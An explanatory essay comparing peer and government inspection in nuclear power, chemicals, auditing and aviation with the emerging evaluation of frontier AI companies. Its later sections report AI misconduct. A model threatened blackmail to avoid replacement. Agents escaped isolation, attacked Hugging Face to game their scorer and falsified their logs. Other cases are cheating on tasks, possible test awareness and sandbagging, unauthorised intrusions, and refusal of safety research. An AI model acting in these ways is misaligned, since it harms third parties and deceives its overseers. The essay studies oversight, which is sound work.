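| Aircraft design | The manufacturer's employees, on the regulator's behalf | The manufacturer and the regulator | The regulator can refuse to certify the aircraft |

### Nuclear plants and their peers

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months after that advice, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its president answers to a board made up mostly of chief executives from the companies it inspects.

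The inspections are thorough, despite the apparent risk of leniency. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual*. At the time, a team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and discussing their findings. They did not write their reports as checklists, because INPO didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

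Twenty people working on site for two weeks put in 40 weeks of work, far more than Gujarat's auditors spent at each factory. The visitors can also take good ideas home. INPO shares useful lessons with every plant after removing the name of the site.

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. At a conference, usually in November, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them everyone's grades. When the oil spill commission examined the system, about 40% of sites had a 1 and most of the others had a 2. Between 10% and 15%, or seven to ten sites, had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

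People who live near a plant never see its grade. Secrecy can protect a bad plant, but it also makes staff more willing to talk to inspectors. The benefit of an inspection depends on both what it uncovers and what happens next:

share of faults repaired = share that inspectors find × share of those that the plant repairs

Suppose that inspectors find 80% of faults when the results stay private, and the plant repairs 70% of those, so 56% of all faults get repaired. If every finding went straight to the regulator, staff might say less and inspectors might find only 40%. Even if the plant then repaired 95% of those, only 38% of all faults would be repaired. With these invented numbers, private inspection does better only if the plant repairs more than 47.5% of the faults inspectors find, so INPO needs some way to make plants act.

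One incentive is embarrassment in front of the other chief executives, and another may be money. A contributor to an online forum for nuclear workers (2012) wrote that a good INPO rating keeps a plant's insurance rate lower. That anonymous remark is poor evidence of how much money is involved, but the companies clearly have a financial interest in one another's safety. They insure much of their property through a mutual company they own. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The title of the best-known book on INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their position well.

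The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants itself and can close them. INPO meets it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, use Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

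The regulator can also check how well INPO's inspectors do their job. An NRC official who watched an evaluation at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote a memo praising the team's preparation and the way its members shared information with each other and with the plant's owner (NRC, 1991).

### How much credit INPO deserves

Rees considered INPO a surprising success, and the industry's record has improved. In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. For most of this century, plants have produced around 90%. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the regulator put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

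It's hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and large companies bought plants from smaller ones that had struggled to run them. Competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running, which raises output whether or not it makes the plants safer.

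Meltdowns are too rare to settle the question. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without one. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500 reactor-years, which would mean a meltdown about every 16 years in a fleet of 95 reactors.

There has also been at least one very near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had taken years, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing includes a report by Congress's auditors whose title calls on the NRC to resolve the plant's problems "more aggressively". Two sets of inspectors provide less protection than expected if each assumes that the other would have noticed a problem.

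King and Lenox give reasons to doubt that other industries could copy INPO. Only a few companies ran nuclear plants, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that didn't cooperate.

The NRC is cutting the hours of its routine inspections by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), and justifies this partly by the industry's improved performance. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, but visits by regional teams will be smaller or less frequent, and inspectors will do some of the work remotely. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), plants will also run their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing.

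If the reactors are safer, it makes sense to inspect them for fewer hours. But the good record came from a period when the regulator looked more closely, so it doesn't show what would happen under lighter inspection. Staff will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance under the new rules, so the official record could look better even if nothing changed at the plants. Peer inspectors may find it harder to get a reluctant chief executive to act if the regulator seems less likely to turn up.

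Other authorities have gone much further and regretted it. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme in 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Chemical companies without inspectors

The chemical industry had much the same reason as the nuclear industry to police itself. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could lose its reputation because of a careless one.

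The American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't limit how much pollution a company could emit. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside a company had to check its report, and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

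King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill companies must report:

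weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

A spill must be reported once it reaches one pound of arsenic or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts count equally. King and Lenox then estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far above or below that figure it was.

Members were dirtier than similar non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about the same rate. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half during this period, so a member that looked only at its own figures might well have believed the programme was working.

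The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is fairly weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record in other years, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, that comparison can measure the effect of membership only in companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 over the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. Even so, these figures give no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner.

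King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care worked as a smoke screen, because a dirty company that joined could look much like every other member and face less public pressure than if it had stayed outside. They also point out that the industry was protecting its reputation, which a trade association can improve without improving anything else. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up Responsible Care, so the programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation.

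Self-regulation may also have reduced accidents at plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) counts it among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. Self-regulation could reduce accidents without reducing routine pollution, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people.

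### Outside certification of chemical companies

When *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported Lenox's results, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, the programme required every member to have independent, accredited firms audit its headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to complete the first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

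Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification reduced emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at non-members' plants

If members' emissions fell by 30% after 2005 and non-members' fell by 25%, only the five-point difference would be attributed to certification. Vidovic and colleagues found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li and colleagues applied the same method to accidents, using 1,136 plants, and also found no significant effect.

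One explanation is that the auditors were checking management systems rather than emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an earlier draft of their study that the certificate shows a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but doesn't limit emissions. An honest and competent auditor could therefore certify a dirty plant if it had such a system.

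Another explanation is that certification couldn't change much because the law already required companies to do most of the same things. The draft cites an estimate that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Outside certification seems to have worked elsewhere. The same draft describes two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than uncertified plants. The difference in results is puzzling, because the association modelled its own certificate on ISO 14001. But plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001, and those that do may already intend to improve. Responsible Care required all its members to get a certificate, including those that had joined to hide poor performance.

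King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and punish the bad ones. The chemical industry's later experience suggests that what the outsiders check also matters a great deal. INPO's teams look at how people run the plant, and the NRC can act on what they find. Certification gave the chemical industry outside inspectors, but they assessed management systems, and their reports did not go to a regulator.

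### Two ways to inspect auditors

The closest comparison between peer review and government-backed inspection comes from company audits, which have undergone both. Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed each other. Each firm chose another to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits, usually every three years. The reviewer then published an opinion that was clean, modified (meaning it had reservations) or adverse.

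Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that audit firms' peer review opinions carried information, although friendly firms reviewing each other might be expected to produce meaningless praise. Firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. Clients could have been responding to problems they had noticed themselves, but that would still mean the reviewers had noticed them too.

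But a clean opinion did not guarantee that a firm's audits were sound. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen one around the time Enron collapsed. A few months later, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced self-regulation for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors and pays for them mainly through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so audit firms neither choose nor pay the people who inspect them.

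In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) concluded that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms after the change. Companies choosing an auditor didn't seem to find the PCAOB's reports useful. Peer review continued, but it no longer covered audits of listed companies, and its reports became less informative too.

The main reason is what the PCAOB publishes. Its public reports describe faults inspectors found in particular audits but don't give the firm an overall grade. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman found that peer review reports had been useful mainly because they contained the kind of information the board doesn't disclose.

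Lennox and Pittman show that the PCAOB also used peer review reports to identify weaker firms for its first round of inspections. Many firms then left the peer review programme, although they could have stayed in it while also undergoing PCAOB inspections. The board's arrival thus reduced a source of information that it had found useful.

However, informing clients is only one purpose of an inspection. DeFond (2010, *How should the auditors be audited?*) argues that uninformative reports don't make the inspections ineffective, because the board is more concerned with improving audits than with helping companies choose between auditors. A firm has a reason to repair its quality controls within the year if doing so keeps the criticism secret. INPO makes the same bargain when it keeps its grades from the public.

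PCAOB inspectors appear to be tougher than peer reviewers. A comparison of 106 PCAOB reports on smaller audit firms with 2,355 peer reviews found that the PCAOB reports identified significantly more faulty audits and more weaknesses in independence. Part of the gap may be due to which firms' reports were compared. If the 106 reports were public because the firms hadn't fixed their problems within a year, they came from unusually weak or stubborn firms.

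The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from outside the United States. Foreign audit firms need PCAOB approval if their clients sell shares in America, but some governments have refused to let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. An auditor who wants to please a client has little reason to do either, though more warnings aren't always better, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways.

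Clients therefore learned more from peer review about which firm to hire, while government-backed inspection probably did more to improve the audits. The two periods are hard to compare because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed much else, including the penalties for fraud. Still, the comparison suggests that the two methods can work together, with peers identifying the firms that most need a visit from inspectors with power over them. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee those who audit AI companies.

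### Aircraft makers who check their own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design before it can carry passengers in the United States. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. They know the aircraft and can see all the documents, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. The Deepwater Horizon commission mentioned such engineers as an example of self-policing in an industry where each company's performance affects the reputation of the rest.

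Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor had set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In its final report in 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing employees who worked on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had faced pressure from the company, and that some of them knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on to the FAA.

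The FAA also lacked information that should have reached it directly. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who were deciding what training pilots would need about MCAS. The officials left MCAS out of their final report. The two Boeing pilots were not checking the design on the FAA's behalf, so ending delegation would not have prevented this deception. But a regulator that does little of the technical work itself is easier to deceive, because it has fewer people who might notice an omission.

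The US Navy also relies on insiders to check insiders' work, with better results. It had lost about one submarine every three years outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. It then created a certification system called SUBSAFE. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine since. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason for the change.

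SUBSAFE separates the people who check from the people with a deadline. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group runs the safety certification. All three groups work for the Navy, but the managers can't overrule the other two to save time or money. Boeing's checkers had no such protection, and Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders, a pressure the Navy doesn't face.

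In December 2020, Congress moved the American system somewhat closer to the Navy's. A new law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law did not end delegation, because the FAA would then have needed many more engineers.

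After the crashes, the FAA took back a related task, the final inspection of each new 737 MAX before delivery. In September 2025, it let Boeing employees resume these inspections, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing the rest. Because both groups inspected similar aircraft from the same factory, the FAA could compare how many faults each found.

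## What evaluators of frontier AI can see and what they have found

Unlike FAA inspectors, who can compare a new 737 with a design their agency has approved, evaluators of frontier AI have no such design to work from. Developers train a model on vast amounts of text and other data, and learn what it can do and how it behaves mainly by testing it.

Some tests measure a model's capabilities, such as how well it finds security holes in software. Others measure safeguards, such as how easily someone can get a model to help with a biological weapon despite the developer's precautions. Alignment tests look at whether a model pursues its developers' aims when it could do something else, such as cheat or hide a mistake. Evaluators can also examine the company itself, including who uses unreleased models and whether anyone reads the warnings from its monitoring systems. Customers can test a model's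 capabilities themselves, but they have no way of knowing whether the company reads those warnings.

### From a public account to internal records

Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Such access can be enough for an important discovery. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a service that lets OpenAI's customers train its models further. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers couldn't look inside GPT-4o to find out why, but OpenAI's staff could. A few months later, the staff linked the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when the model processed the words of villains.

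Tests done after a model's release come too late to influence that release, so developers let some evaluators test a model beforehand, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send questions to a model on the developer's computers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The models included an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research.

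The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two new security flaws. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but later combined them with another kind of attack and got past those protections about half the time. The team included specialists in both computer security and AI agents, and either group alone might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were harmless.

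Early access can be very short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its testing, and a short list of results after four days may reflect the limited time more than the model itself.

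Developers have also acted as external peers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, run with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Both companies found strengths as well as faults in the other's models. But they tested only models, whereas INPO's teams inspect how people run a plant. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it.

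A developer's own staff can test a model for longest and see the most. They publish some results in a "system card", a report released with a new model. In the one for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic described a fictional test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic was willing to publish this unflattering result, but readers can't tell which other tests it ran, and companies often give few details of how they got their results.

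Evaluators learn more if they can also see a model's internals and the company's records. Internals include the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the values the model computes as it produces an answer. Records include logs of what AI agents have done inside the company, incident reports, and the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, read unedited chains of thought when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's internal risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from agents they use internally.

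### Four levels of assurance

The company usually decides what the evaluator sees, so more access doesn't automatically justify more confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much a reader can rely on the conclusions, using levels they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
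| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

METR's test of GPT-5, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), illustrates how evaluators depend on the company. METR worried that its measurements might be misleading, for example because the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI answered a written "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident in its results. The checklist probably helped, since a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false answer than by leaving a fact out, but METR could not have distinguished truthful answers from careful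 lies.

The higher levels also require breadth. An evaluator who spends weeks on one monitoring system may understand it better than most of the company's staff do but still be unable to say whether the company as a whole is safe.

### On site at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several flaws that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which an evaluator with only API access would have lacked.

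METR then ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. A Reuters story carried by CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building. They too found several new flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers haven't verified this.

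In the same summer, METR and Redwood also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This investigation was separate from the monitoring exercise and had a larger team and a different subject. The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, when the monitoring exercise had already begun, and METR (2026) gives their last days on site as 15 and 16 August, after that exercise had ended. Charnock and colleagues, who wrote in September, mention only the investigation.

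| | Anthropic monitoring | OpenAI monitoring | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | One each from METR and Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | The monitoring system as it stood by 21 July | What the agents did and why, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
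| Main limit | Other systems out of scope | Fixes not verified | Safeguards and planned fixes out of scope |

The three engagements together took less than 13 person-weeks, compared with the roughly 40 person-weeks that INPO's teams spent on site at a single nuclear plant.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some found a way to communicate, and several hundred then broke into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know this was happening. Its staff had better access to the agents' records than any outsider could have had, but that access didn't help because nobody was looking at the right records.

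The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They could not investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how its training had produced the behaviour, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. OpenAI's own report covers a longer period. The investigators didn't see it before publication and didn't check its claims.

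The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wanted to trick the program that would score their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Because they wrongly believed it would read the full record of their actions, some learned to falsify parts of the record. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries.

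The evidence got much better during the investigation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of individual agents. The investigators learned on their second visit that OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of a break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the break-in happened, but they're a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI added every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

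To check whether their collection of agents was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. By the 3 ÷ n rule, even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of messages could still have come from agents they had never seen.

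Nobody could read all the transcripts. Even if each had only a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work, and many were several times longer. The investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

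Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. Running more copies of Sol would have averaged out random errors but not a bias toward the agent that all the copies shared. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though models from different companies may share some faults.

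The investigators also could not question the main model in the attack, a research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They could not confirm OpenAI's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign of redaction. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, and some seemed to break off early. All the falsified entries they found were obvious, small-scale trials, and better forgeries would have been harder to spot. The number of messages is among the firmer findings because it comes from the message board itself. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it relies on what the agents wrote about their own reasons, and another AI selected most of those passages.

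### The case for embedded access

Charnock and colleagues want developers to host evaluators permanently. Their main argument is that the danger from an agent inside a company depends on which tasks staff give it, which systems it can reach and who watches it. A developer could build a copy of this environment for evaluators to test remotely, but the evaluators would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate, and the original changes constantly.

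They also argue that having evaluators work on site can be safer for the company than giving them remote access. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and a thief who steals one gets the same access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though it worked only for models already open to the public. Evaluators who use the company's own devices in a locked room have less that can be stolen.

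People on site can also ask questions when something looks odd. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the first set of transcripts was unrepresentative, and the investigators got a better one by asking how OpenAI had compiled the first. They could have asked by email, but a company in a crisis may answer a person in the next room sooner.

Developers' most obvious objection is that evaluators will learn trade secrets, including some they overhear, and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, limits on what evaluators can take with them, and a waiting period before they can join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. An evaluator under a similar rule might be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who can often join a competitor without waiting.

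A harder problem is that evaluators may find something embarrassing or illegal. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits by refusing to host one. Charnock and colleagues think developers will mostly have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be worthless. They are right, but the risk still gives a cautious company a good reason to wait for others to host assessments first.

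All three engagements found things that the developers hadn't known or hadn't yet worked out, which is encouraging for such small efforts. But nobody has compared an evaluator on site with an equally well-funded one working remotely, and finding flaws does not necessarily prevent accidents. Embedded assessments have so far had no control group, unlike the pollution audits in Gujarat. Permanent evaluators might understand the systems far better after two years in the same building, but they would also get to know the staff and might find it much harder to write a critical report.

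### Three answers from one test

Some things are hard to measure however much access an evaluator has. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, starts from how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = Λ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Λ is the function from the study of promotion committees that turns a grade into a probability. The grade is zero when t equals h, and Λ then gives 50%, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

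In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
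| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

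METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A second evaluator or OpenAI's own staff would have had to make the same choice if they had used the same tasks. Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would help, but somebody has to write them and find skilled people to spend weeks doing them for comparison.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the general trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but most of the evidence for it came from outside METR's own test, and some came from the company whose model METR was judging.

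### Models that notice the test

Alignment tests have the problem Martin Lee had when he watched Paterson operate, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being observed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training reduced the o3 model's covert actions from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that part of this improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests rather than becoming more honest.

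METR had a related difficulty with Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones too. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less.

A drop in the number of cases that monitors catch can mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 90% of it, so staff see 90 cases. With the next model, they see only nine. That model may have misbehaved ten times with the monitors still catching 90%, or 100 times with the monitors catching 9%. The company can find out which is true only by testing the monitors separately. METR thinks evaluators can't check this with ordinary tests before release, because they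 would need deep access to internal systems.

Evaluators disagree about how much they can already conclude. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting. He also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of any goal beyond the task they were given. Both can be true because many different tests can support a broad conclusion even if no single test does. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, considers test results among the best evidence available on whether a model is safe, but says it is hard to tell at any given time whether they are enough.

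### Outside evaluators' mistakes

Independence doesn't make evaluators competent at everything. In 2026, Irregular, a security company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, set up tests for Anthropic's models. The models should have attacked only imitation targets, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. Charnock and colleagues report that the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

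Nobody noticed the problem at first. Anthropic was partly at fault too, because it could also have watched what its models were doing. It would be unfair to expect METR to have caught the problem, since its March visit to Anthropic covered only some of the monitoring systems and someone else had built the test environment. Meta had a similar incident, according to news reports in August, when a misconfigured test let one of its models reach the internet and break into another company's systems.

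Giving a model hacking tools to test it is itself dangerous. The most important precaution here would have been fairly simple. Before the first run, either Irregular or Anthropic could have checked whether the test machine could reach an outside website.

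## Who appoints, pays and restricts the evaluators of frontier AI

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators worked inside AI companies for at most a few weeks at a time, by special arrangement. On 12 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In the accord, which is voluntary, the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

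These promises left most of the terms open. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made arrangements with evaluators, on very different terms.

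### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

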